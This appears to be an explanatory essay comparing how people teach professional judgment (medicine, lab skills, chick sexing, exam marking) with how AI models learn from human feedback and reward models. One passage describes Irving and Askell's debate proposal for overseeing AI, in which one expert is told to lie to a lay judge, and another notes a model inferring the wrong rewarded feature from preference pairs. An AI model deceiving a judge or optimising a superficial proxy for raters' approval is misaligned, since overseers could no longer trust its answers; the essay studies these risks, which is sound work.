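# What the teaching of professional judgment among people shows about what AI can learn from feedback

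## What does it mean to teach a judgment, and how can we tell that it was learned?

Professional judgment means deciding particular cases that a profession's written rules do not settle. A radiologist decides whether a faint shadow on a film is a tumour, an examiner decides whether an essay deserves a pass, and a judge decides how long a particular burglar should spend in prison. People learn to make such decisions largely from other people, who show them examples and correct and comment on their attempts. Companies now train AI models partly on the same kinds of feedback. People rate the models' answers, choose between them, correct them and comment on them. How well people teach judgment to each other may therefore be evidence about what models can learn this way.

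A doctor writing on the medical website KevinMD (2013) remembers one such lesson. A senior physician clipped a patient's chest X-rays to a row of light boxes and asked a group of students on their first hospital rotations what they saw. Although they knew a fair amount of anatomy and pathology, they said nothing. When he pressed them, the bravest pointed out the lungs, the ribs and spine, the heart and its vessels, and the diaphragm. The physician called that a start and kept asking. The student had made no mistakes but had only listed the parts that any chest contains. *Bodies of Seeing*, a doctoral thesis that draws on video of X-ray teaching, describes how teachers correct students who misread an image, using gestures over the image along with anatomical and technical knowledge.

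Better data reduce the need for judgment but don't eliminate it. *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty* (2026) takes an example from the aftermath of the Sally Clark case, in which an English court wrongly convicted a mother of murdering her two sons. Best and colleagues had worked out how likely abuse is among children with a certain history and certain signs. They warned that applying that figure to a particular child is "a very delicate task", because it depends on what else the clinician knows about the child and the family.

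### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave this difficulty its usual name, tacit knowledge, meaning what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. His earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains how this happens. A cyclist stays upright through many small muscular acts, which she relies on while attending to the ride. If she turned her full attention to them, she would wobble. On this account, a doctor making a diagnosis likewise attends to the disease while relying on a pattern of clues, many of which she could not list if asked.

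Polanyi liked to illustrate this with a story, which he told to a student assembly in Strasbourg in 1960, according to Gelwick, in *Michael Polanyi and the Philosophy of Medicine*. A psychiatrist showed his class a patient who was having a mild fit. The students argued afterwards about whether the seizure was epileptic or hystero-epileptic. The psychiatrist settled it: they had seen a true epileptic seizure. "I cannot tell you how to recognize it," he added, in the version that Jha, in *The Tacit-Explicit Connection*, quotes; they would learn that with more experience. So the students went home with a label and no reasons, which is also what a model gets from much of its feedback. (They had only the psychiatrist's word that the label was right.)

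People suspected that judgment might not be teachable long before Polanyi. Kant argued for this in *The Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A rule does not settle whether a particular case falls under it. You can add a second rule for applying the first, but the same question then comes up for the second, and so on without end. At some point a person simply has to see that the case fits. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that can be practised but not taught, and remarked that a physician or a judge may know the rules well enough to lecture on them and still blunder in applying them. He did allow that examples sharpen judgment, which is a large concession because examples are much of what teachers supply.

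Near the end of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether there is expert judgment about whether a person's show of feeling is genuine. He answers that there is, at least in the sense that some people judge better than others. Some people can learn to judge better, through experience rather than by taking a course, and another person can teach them by giving the right tip from time to time. He writes, "What one acquires here is not a technique; one learns correct judgments." He adds that this kind of judgment does have some rules, though they are unsystematic and it takes experience to use them well.

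Wittgenstein writes in that passage that *some* can learn, so a judgment may be teachable to one pupil and not to another. He also writes that those who understand people better generally make more correct predictions. This gives us a way to recognize better judges without relying on the teacher's authority.

Scholars disagree about whether experts could write all of this down if they tried harder. Thornton (2006) argues in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine* that even the research evidence behind medical guidelines rests on good judgment that no guideline can capture. Rousse and Scapini (2026) similarly argue in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that good coaches can talk about their judgment, but their explanations only approximate it. They also report the opposing view of the psychologist Fernand Gobet, who attributes expert performance to discrete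 structures in memory that allow rapid pattern recognition. If Gobet is right, researchers could describe much of what experts cannot say. The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka, whose position *Uncovering Tacit Knowledge* adopts, thinks people can convey part of this knowledge through metaphors, analogies and stories.

A teacher could reasonably give this dispute little weight, because a skill that cannot be put into words can still be learned from feedback. Polanyi himself cited experiments that show this. Lazarus and McLeary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shock when one of these syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones. Hefferline and colleagues found that people could learn to switch off an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight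 for them to feel. In both experiments, people learned from feedback alone something that nobody had told them and that they could not have told anyone else. These tasks were easy and the feedback was prompt, close to the conditions under which Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later argued that intuition becomes trustworthy. Reading a chest film is much harder.

Polanyi wrote that a teacher who defines a word by pointing at instances leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. How much a lesson teaches therefore depends on the learner as much as on the lesson.

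### How a model learns from feedback

A language model first trains on a very large body of text, from which it learns to continue a passage plausibly. Learning from human feedback comes afterwards, and in its basic form it goes like this:

1. The model produces outputs, say two answers to the same medical question.
2. People judge the outputs. They may rate each one, choose the better of the two, correct a mistake or write a comment.
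3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. It can then score any answer, including answers that no person has read.
4. Developers train the first model further so that its answers earn higher scores. Then they collect judgments on the new answers and go round again.

Many reward models turn scores into predictions with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

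P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even split. If A leads by one point, it should win 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. When raters split evenly, the fitted difference in scores is zero, whether they were all guessing or half of them wanted a cautious answer and half a frank one.

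Developers train models on people's judgments of specific cases because much of what they want from a model is tacit. Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that human values are too complex for anyone to write down as rules, and that people often cannot report the reasoning behind their own intuitions. But people may still be able to say which of two actions is better in a specific case. A model trained on enough of these verdicts should end up with the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules" that people have.

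### The benchmark argument

Experts may try to teach a judgment to able novices with examples, corrections and explanations, and find that the novices still do not judge new cases as the experts do. One could argue that models will not learn that judgment from feedback either, since people give them the same kinds of feedback, and usually less of it per case. If this argument is sound, anyone who wants to know what feedback can teach a model should look first at what it has taught people.

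A related claim, about judgments that people do pass on, though imperfectly, is that if two trained experts agree in 80 cases out of 100, a model cannot match the experts in more than about 80, because there is no single expert answer to match. Whether that follows depends partly on whether we compare the model with one expert or with the pooled view of many.

Both claims need testing. The first is true only if the *signal* is what limits novices, but other things may limit them. Trainees tire, forget, and see a limited number of films before they qualify, while a model can go through far more cases than any person sees in a career. On the other hand, each lesson the model gets may carry very little information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so 100,000 such choices carry at most 12.5 kilobytes, about as much as a plain-text file of two thousand words. At the light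 box, a teacher points to part of the film and answers the trainee with a question, and a week later the trainee hears how the patient is doing.

The benchmark could also be wrong in the other direction, because a judgment that people easily learn from each other might be hard for a model. People may learn it easily because they already have experience that no rater provides, such as having been ill themselves.

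Medical educators often assume the argument's first step. Papadimos, Hsu and Pappada (2026), in *Insights From Michael Polanyi*, write that a learner who is not physically with the teacher during an examination or a procedure will very probably fail to replicate the skill. They doubt that AI will ever fully master this side of teaching, though they welcome it as a supplement. Their editorial includes no measurements comparing students who learned at the bedside with students who did not, and they say that passing on tacit knowledge through simulation still needs extensive evaluation.

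The benchmark argument has no established name. Its closest precedent is a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell, who proposed testing whether certain training methods would work with real human judges by having people play the models' roles. Their main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the all-human version, two experts in some field argue in front of a layperson. One expert is told to lie, and the experimenters see whether the honest one wins. One reason to use people was that AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language. Today's systems can, but the question of whether the method works with human judges remains.

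In an informal trial of their own, on a problem in theoretical computer science, a layperson acting as judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar over the honest expert. The expert never corrected the misunderstanding because the expert could not tell what the judge was thinking. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout. Teachers face the same problem, since a correction helps only if it addresses the mistake the pupil is actually making.

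Irving and Askell ask whether training can make people better judges, and whether skill in judging one field carries over to another. They do not claim that what people can teach each other limits what models can learn, and if anything they hope it doesn't. A judge can often follow an argument she could never have come up with, so debate might lead her to correct answers she couldn't reach unaided. They add that this may hold only for judges above some threshold of ability, which they call an intuition, and that below it debate could amplify the judge's biases instead. But if their hope is even partly met, the companion claim cannot be right as it stands, since the unaided agreement of experts would no longer mark the limit.

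### When has someone learned a judgment?

To use human teaching as a benchmark, we have to know when it worked. We can check whether the trained people agree with each other, whether later events prove them right, and whether novices judge *new* cases better than they did before the teaching and better than similar novices who weren't taught. The cases have to be new because students can memorise the ones they have already seen. Forecasting shows that people can do well on both of the last two checks without having to agree with each other. In the Good Judgment Project, a study in which volunteers predicted world events, some amateurs beat many professional forecasters and stayed accurate for years. Irving and Askell report that a brief training in probability still improved participants' forecasts one to two years later.

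Agreement is the easiest of these to check, though, and much of the evidence about professions consists of measures of agreement, so the numbers need careful reading.

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same answer. Suppose two radiologists each look at 100 films and judge whether each patient needs a further scan.

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no |
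|---|---|---|
| **First reader: yes** | 20 | 10 |
| **First reader: no** | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 films, or 0.80. That sounds good until one remembers that two people who answered at random would also agree quite often. Each reader says yes to 30% of the films. If they did so without looking, both would say yes to 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the films and both would say no to 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Chance alone gives 0.58. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance the readers covered:

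kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance. In a widely used scale, Landis and Koch (1977) labeled values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though they admitted that these labels were arbitrary.

Kappa can change a lot even when the readers agree equally often, because it also depends on how often they say yes. If they still agree on 80 films and disagree on 10 in each direction, but the agreements are 40 yeses and 40 noes, chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60. If the agreements are instead 2 yeses and 78 noes, as they might be for a rare disease, chance agreement rises to about 0.79 and kappa falls to 0.05. It is therefore always worth asking for the raw table, since a low kappa may mean that the experts are poor at the task, or that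 the condition is rare and they disagree about the few positive cases.

Marks and prison sentences are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, so researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases. Suppose examiners mark a pile of essays, and the variance in marks is 9 from differences between the essays, 2 from some examiners being harsher than others, and 4 from everything else. The ICC is 9 / (9 + 2 + 4) = 0.60. Some studies leave out the harshness term, on the grounds that only the ranking of the essays matters, which gives 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69. The ICC also depends on how much the essays differ. If the same examiners marked essays of more similar quality, with a variance of 3, the first version of the ICC would drop to 3 / (3 + 2 + 4) = 0.33, even if they marked just as carefully.

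Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Its advantage is that it can be used with any number of raters, with missing data, and with categories, ranks or numbers. For the two radiologists it is 0.53, almost the same as kappa.

### Why experts disagree, and why agreement is not enough

These coefficients measure how much two experts differ but not why, and the reason matters more for teaching. Some disagreement is random error, which would change if the same person judged the same case again. Some is a difference in severity, as when one examiner marks everything two points lower than a colleague. Some is a difference in standards, as when one examiner rewards a risky argument, another rewards a careful one, and both would defend their marks because they hold different views of what a good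 answer is.

With the right data, we can separate random error, severity and stable patterns in people's judgments, at least roughly. If people are shown the same case twice without being told, changes in their answers reveal random error. Comparing their averages over the same set of cases shows differences in severity. If the remaining differences are stable, they reflect a pattern of some kind, and someone then has to ask the experts for their reasons.

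Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein draw a similar map in *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in professional judgment. They distinguish occasion noise (the same person on a different day), level noise (different averages) and stable pattern noise (lasting personal differences in how people react to particular cases), and the three add up when one squares them:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

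The fit with the kinds of disagreement above is close but not exact. Stable pattern noise includes quirks that people would reject if they noticed them, such as leniency toward defendants who resemble a relative. A difference in standards remains after people notice it, and it is not obviously unwanted. Irving and Askell expect people to disagree somewhat about what is good even after full information and unlimited reflection. They would count an AI system as aligned if it recognised such a disagreement and acted in a way that is reasonable whichever side is right, which means it would not need to match every expert.

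Two judges can agree often and still be wrong. Suppose later tests reveal the true answer for every film the two radiologists read. On each of the 20 films where they disagreed, exactly one of them was wrong. That makes at least 20 errors in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy cannot be higher than 90%. If they were also both wrong on all 80 films where they agreed, their average accuracy would be only 10%, with the same kappa of 0.52. People who trained under one teacher can easily share that teacher's mistakes. If the psychiatrist in Polanyi's story had been wrong about the seizure, his best students would have learned to make the same mistake, and they would still have agreed with one another.

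Some judgments cannot be tested later. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, but no later event shows that an essay deserved 14 and not 12. Wittgenstein noted that people with normal sight generally agree about colours, and that this agreement is part of what it is to have colour words. He added that there is no such general agreement about whether a feeling is genuine. Essay marks seem to fall between the two. Examiners' shared practice does much to determine what a 14 is, so their agreement counts for more than agreement among radiologists does, and it is harder to say what it would mean for all of them to be wrong.

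Testing feedback on models raises the same problem. Irving and Askell point out that where the truth is available, developers would simply train on it, using outcome labels (what later happened) instead of an expert's opinion. Without it, they have nothing to check the training against. Irving and Askell propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not, then working up to questions of value, whose answers nobody can look up.

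## What do experts pass on to apprentices, and what do they leave unsaid?

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. Nobody needed an expert's opinion to tell whether a laboratory had learned to build one, because the laser either worked or it didn't. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to, and Collins interviewed people at all of them.

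Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Even then, the first attempt often failed, and they had to go back. Twice people told Collins that they had tried, without success, to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

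Some of this was secrecy, as competing laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But the people with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A group that tried to meet this standard could not overcome the difficulties. Yet a British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

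Physics Today's interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives another example. People who had seen a working laser copied its metal frame, which held a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode, without needing to know why that arrangement was right. People who had only a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy. That made the connecting lead too long, and the laser didn't work. A sentence in the published article telling readers to keep the lead short would have worked as well as a visit, but the knowledge was still tacit, only because nobody had yet noticed that the lead's length mattered.

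Collins later studied a skill that was harder to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he describes attempts to measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing after being set vibrating. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q, and they wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for about twenty years, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million.

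Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group kept trying, largely because working beside Checkhov had convinced them that the Russian results were genuine. He came back in June 1999, and after another week they measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American-grown crystal, with no Russian present, so the skill had passed to a new person and worked on a new case.

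Part of what they learned was how to work faster. Checkhov pumped the air out of the chamber for half as long as they did and hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, which let him fit in more attempts. He also greased the thread. The Russians had published advice to use a fatty film, such as pork fat, but no phrase conveys how much to use. A Glasgow experimenter learned to judge the amount by looking at the band of grease that the thread left on the crystal. Above all, the group said, they learned patience. They used to accept a value after a morning of runs that agreed, whereas Checkhov would spend days changing one thing after another by tiny amounts before he accepted one.

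Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that such visits can pass on: tricks that people conceal or have no room to print, details that one side doesn't realise the other needs, things that have to be pointed at or felt, habits whose importance neither side has noticed, and abilities that people may never manage to explain, such as a native speaker's command of grammar. He thought that none of the last and most mysterious kind had passed between Moscow and Glasgow. He also suggested that papers could convey some of the patience needed if experimenters reported how many runs a result had taken them. An Australian group briefly reported its own replication that July, so contact was not the only route to the result.

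### Habits that doctors carry with them

These are small studies of people building apparatus, and Collins admits that he chose the laser because it suited his argument. Studies in medicine are larger and concern judgments about patients. In the United States, new doctors spend several years in residency, treating patients under the supervision of senior doctors. If residents pick up their teachers' judgment, it should show in what they do after they leave.

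Asch (2009), in *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors*, summarises a study that he and his colleagues published in *JAMA*. They grouped 4,124 obstetricians by the 107 programmes where they had trained, then ranked the programmes by how often the graduates' patients suffered major complications, such as haemorrhage, infection or tearing, in 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. After adjustment for differences between the patients and for each doctor's sex, state and years of experience, the rate was 10.3% for graduates of the best fifth of programmes and 13.6% for graduates of the worst fifth, a difference of about one complication in every 30 births.

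The researchers sorted the programmes by the same rates they then compared, so luck alone would have produced some gap, especially with an average of only about 39 doctors per programme. But programmes that did well on one complication tended to do well on the others too, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Selection is a more serious alternative explanation, since the best programmes attract the most talented applicants, who might have become good obstetricians anywhere. To test this, Asch and his colleagues added the doctors' scores on the licensing exams, usually taken around the start of residency, to their analysis. Complete scores were available for 74% of the doctors, and the ranking hardly changed. Asch concludes that either residency matters more than what doctors bring to it, or the exams don't measure clinical ability. The second possibility is hard to rule out, since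 an exam can hardly test how someone handles a difficult birth. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (2012) covered 97 studies, and only Asch's linked where doctors trained to how their patients fared later.

A doctor's spending partly reflects judgments such as whether to order a scan, call in a specialist or keep a patient overnight. A second study, *Spending Patterns in Region of Residency Training and Subsequent Expenditures for Care* (Chen, Petterson and colleagues, 2014), examined 2,851 family doctors and internists and their 491,948 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. The researchers grouped regions by how much doctors there spent, then compared doctors who worked in the same kind of region but had trained in different kinds. In high-spending regions, doctors who had trained in a high-spending region spent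 $1,926 more per patient per year than those who had trained in a low-spending one. The difference was $897 in average regions and $533 in low-spending regions, the last too small to distinguish from chance. After adjusting for differences between patients, communities and doctors, the researchers still found a gap of 7%, or about $522 per patient.

The gap also shrank with time. In George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014), an announcement of the same study, the difference is $2,434 among doctors in their first seven years after residency and no longer significant among those 16 to 19 years out. This looks like a habit wearing off. It also counts somewhat against selection, because a cautious or lavish temperament that drew someone to a particular programme should last longer. But all the spending data come from 2011, so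 the doctors who had been out longest had also trained earliest, when training may have differed less between regions.

Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, partly avoided this problem by measuring the same doctors twice. They followed 2,714 internists who moved to a new region after residency. A decade later, the internists' ability to practise suitably conservative care had declined more in regions where doctors used medical services more heavily. The internists may have chosen regions that suited them, but it seems at least as likely that they kept learning from their new colleagues after their formal training ended.

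Apprentices seem to absorb what the people around them do, whether or not it is good for patients. Residencies presumably don't intend to teach high spending. A model that learned from the decisions of doctors in a high-spending region would probably pick up their spending habits along with their skill, and raters from the same region might not see those habits as something to correct.

### A rule that takes a minute to read

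Doctors absorb habits over years of contact, but could someone have told them the useful part in a few sentences? Philosophers and psychologists have long used chick sexing, which means telling male chicks from female ones on the day they hatch, as a favourite example of a skill that nobody can put into words. Egg producers want to know the sex because males eat as much as females but lay no eggs. The sexer opens the chick's vent with thumbs and forefinger and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. Experts do this about a thousand times an hour and are right more than 98% of the time, yet many claim not to know how. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one who said of a bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

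For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched him work and gave him 18 published pictures, on which he circled the spot he looked at. The psychologists themselves then noticed that the bump at that spot bulges outward in males and is flat or curves inward in females. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed with the sketch.

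Researchers wrote a one-page instruction sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for to sex chicks. Novices who had never sexed a chick sorted 18 pictures, read the sheet for about a minute, and sorted the pictures again in a new order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. Sixteen other novices, who had no instruction, went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals with an average of 24 years in the job scored 72% on the same pictures.

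The novices had also begun to make the experts' mistakes. The correlation between the pictures that novices found hard and those that professionals found hard rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards. If the goal is to judge as the experts do, this is a very large effect for a minute's reading.

The novices had not overtaken the professionals, though. The pictures came from an article about rare and difficult types, and professionals never work from pictures. With a live chick, they can press and release the bump to see its shape better. Weighting each picture by how common its type is raises the professionals' score to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. More seriously, Carlson had marked these same 18 pictures and the psychologists had found their rule by studying them, so the experiment does not show how well the novices would have judged new chicks. It does show that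 at least part of the skill can be put into words. None of the five professionals remembered seeing such a diagram in training.

The rule could be so short because the novices already knew how to do the difficult part, telling a bulge from a hollow, as anyone can. They had just been looking in the wrong place. Horsey generalizes from this, arguing that people learn to tell dogs from cats without lessons because their attention goes to the right features by itself, and that where it doesn't, someone has to direct it. People kept poultry for thousands of years without finding the difference that Japanese sexers discovered in the 1920s.

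### What the tutors didn't mention

Carlson needed two psychologists to find out what he was doing. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for giving experts this kind of help more systematically. An interviewer takes them through particular cases and asks what they noticed, what options they had and why they chose as they did. Researchers use it because experts who describe their work on their own tend to leave out decisions that have become automatic. British trainers faced an extreme version of this problem in 1940, when they needed people who could recognise enemy aircraft. Horsey recounts that some enthusiasts could already do this very well but had no idea how they had learned or how to teach it, so the trainers had to develop their courses partly by trial and error.

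Careful interviews still depend on what the expert can say. Comparing guidance based on what experts say with guidance based on what they do can show how much interviews miss. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for maths tutoring. The study used real online exchanges in which a child in the first five years of school makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and a reply that an expert teacher wrote later. Earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis, and had reduced the interviews to three steps: the tutor identifies the type of error, picks a strategy from a list, and identifies the intention behind that strategy from another list.

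Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking, which it set out in eight steps. They also had it write one version without seeing any exchanges, and another that drew on the exchanges but was limited to three steps, like the experts' version. Then they recruited about 500 people online who had never tutored maths, and randomly gave each of them the experts' guidance, one of GPT-4o's three versions, or no guidance. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies. Each participant then replied to five children's mistakes that had not been used to produce the guidance. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The gap is the expert's score minus the novice's.

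| Guidance given to the novices | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, without any exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the exchanges, in three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own, from interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the exchanges, in its own format | −0.09 |

The eight-step guidance beat the experts' own by 0.52 points, and novices given it scored about as well as the experts. The researchers see this as support for Polanyi and as evidence that the experts' replies contained knowledge the experts had not managed to put into words.

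The breakdown of the scores makes that reading less convincing. The eight-step group gained 0.82 points on caring over the group with the experts' guidance. Since the average gain was 0.52, the gain on usefulness must have been only about 0.2, and it was not statistically significant. The second of the eight steps is for the tutor to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and around 60% of this group's replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts had included encouragement in their guidance too, but as one option in a long list, and they hadn't said that it should come first and nearly every time.

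The three-step guidance from GPT-4o supports this more modest explanation. It came from the same expert replies, but it did no better than the experts' own version and had no step about encouragement. If seeing what experts do were enough, this guidance should have helped. Where guidance did help, a concrete instruction in a prominent place was probably much of the reason.

It also matters that a language model, GPT-4o, did the scoring. To check it, Cho and colleagues asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate 40 replies. GPT-4o ranked the replies much as they did, with a correlation of 0.71 overall and 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness. The average of six tutors' ratings had an ICC of about 0.8, but by the standard formula that means only about 0.4 for a single tutor, so individual tutors were less consistent than the reported figure suggests. xAI's Grok gave similar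 results when it rescored the novices' answers. Still, agreement on the broad ranking of 40 replies doesn't guarantee that tutors would notice a half-point difference, and nobody measured whether any child learned more.

In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, following different sets of guidance. General tutoring tips from two university websites did about as well overall as the eight steps. The tips scored as high or higher on caring, but 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness. So the exchanges contained something specific to teaching maths, which GPT-4o could extract and use. The experiment with novices gives little sign that they learned it.

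### Showing, correcting, explaining and contrasting

An apprentice can learn things from a demonstration that neither person has noticed, like the position of the capacitor, as well as amounts and degrees for which there are no words. But an apprentice who doesn't know which details matter has to copy all of them, which may be how a doctor picks up a region's spending habits. Explanation can fix this quickly once someone has found the feature that matters, as it did for the novice chick sexers. However, that person may well be an outsider, and a wrong explanation can be worse than none, as it was for the laboratory that believed its electrodes had to be exact when it would have done better to copy the banister rail.

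People can learn a skill through correction even when nobody understands how the skill works. The professional chick sexers in Biederman and Shiffrar's study had learned by sexing live chicks and having experts check their answers. When sexers disagreed, they could cut the chick open to settle the matter, so the feedback ultimately rested on the chick's actual sex. The professionals estimated that they had taken a little over two months to reach 95% accuracy and up to six years to reach their best. A working sexer handles a million chicks a year, which is well over 100,000 in two months, although a trainee would get through fewer. This is a slow way for a person to learn what an instruction sheet mostly covers in a minute. But 100,000 labelled examples is not many for a model, so the most laborious way for people to learn may be among the easiest for machines, provided the labels are right.

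Contrasting examples fall between correction and explanation. Two near-identical birds, such as the marsh tit and the willow tit, become easier to tell apart when a field guide points to the wing patch that only one of them has. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a similar contrast in every exchange by pairing a novice's reply with an expert's reply to the same mistake. A rater who chooses the better of two answers also gives a model a contrasting pair, but usually without identifying the difference that mattered. The model must infer from many pairs which differences the rater cared about, and it may settle on the wrong one, such as a cheerful opening.

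## How closely do examiners agree once they have been trained?

Chick sexers can settle a disagreement by cutting the chick open. Examiners have no such check, because an essay's mark is right only in the sense that qualified people would give it. Exam boards therefore work hard to get examiners to agree.

Without such training, people agree very little. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a scale of nine grades. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they used their own standards. The median correlation between readers was only 0.31. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven, but these figures exaggerate the disagreement because with 53 readers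 a few eccentrics can fill most of the scale.

More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers. Diederich and his colleagues traced the rest to a core of agreement about which papers were good and to five "schools of thought" about what to reward. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the schools did not simply follow the professions. The readers' average grade was also far more reliable than any one reader's grade. By the standard formula, the averages from two groups of 53 such readers would correlate at about 0.96.

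### How an exam board trains its examiners

In England, students take GCSEs at about 16 and AS and A levels at about 17 and 18. Ofqual, the exam regulator, counted more than 17 million exam scripts in 2025 and about 73,000 contracts for marking them. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* (2018) describes a survey of examiners in which more than 99% were current or former teachers, with an average of ten years' experience as examiners. Their training is mostly rater calibration, which teaches people who can already judge an essay to use one scale in the same way.

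Each exam paper has a mark scheme, which either lists the points that earn marks or describes what answers at each level look like. Before marking begins, examiners study practice scripts that senior examiners have marked. They then mark another set, and a senior examiner compares their marks with the agreed ones, discusses the differences with them and decides whether to approve them as markers.

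After that, the board keeps checking examiners' marking. About one answer in twenty on an examiner's screen is a "seed", an answer that senior examiners have already given a "definitive" mark. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds. If the examiner's mark is too far from the definitive one, the board may offer guidance, retrain the examiner or stop them from marking. For long answers, some boards instead have two examiners mark the same answer without seeing each other's marks.

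### What a 52% chance of the definitive grade means

Ofqual can also use seeds to measure agreement. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million pairs of marks from summer 2017, nearly all from seeds. For each question, they calculated how far examiners' marks typically differed from the definitive mark. They then added up these differences over all the papers in a qualification and estimated how often the total would change a student's grade.

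Suppose a B runs from 60 to 70 marks and the errors in the total have a standard deviation of 4. A student whose definitive total is 65 will get a B about 79% of the time, while a student at exactly 60 will get one only about half the time. If examiners halve their errors, the first student's chance rises to 99%. It would rise just as much if the errors stayed the same and the grade were twice as wide. So the accuracy of grades depends on how well the exam spreads students out, as well as on the marking.

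The median probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in English language and literature, although only three qualifications in the latter subject had complete data. In every qualification, the chance of receiving either the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 95%. A different grade may also be legitimate, because the definitive mark is a single number chosen by one or more senior examiners, and some answers may have several legitimate marks. Rhead and colleagues expect that counting all of these would raise the probabilities somewhat, but the boards record only one. Even so, a student who needs a particular grade to get into university is harmed as much by a legitimate difference in marking as by a mistake.

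The figures may also overstate how closely examiners agree, because boards prefer fairly clear answers as seeds and examiners may remember a seed they have seen before. To avoid these problems, Holmes, Morin and colleagues, in *Marking consistency studies*, recruited up to eight examiners for each of 23 papers and had them all mark the same 100 ordinary scripts. The table shows the standard deviation of their differences from the marks of the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper, beside the matching figures from live marking. Both are percentages of the marks available.

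| Exam | Same 100 scripts | Live marking |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE mathematics | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GCSE biology | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| GCSE English language | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| A-level economics | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| GCSE English literature | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| AS English literature | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| AS history | 14.8 | 11.2 |

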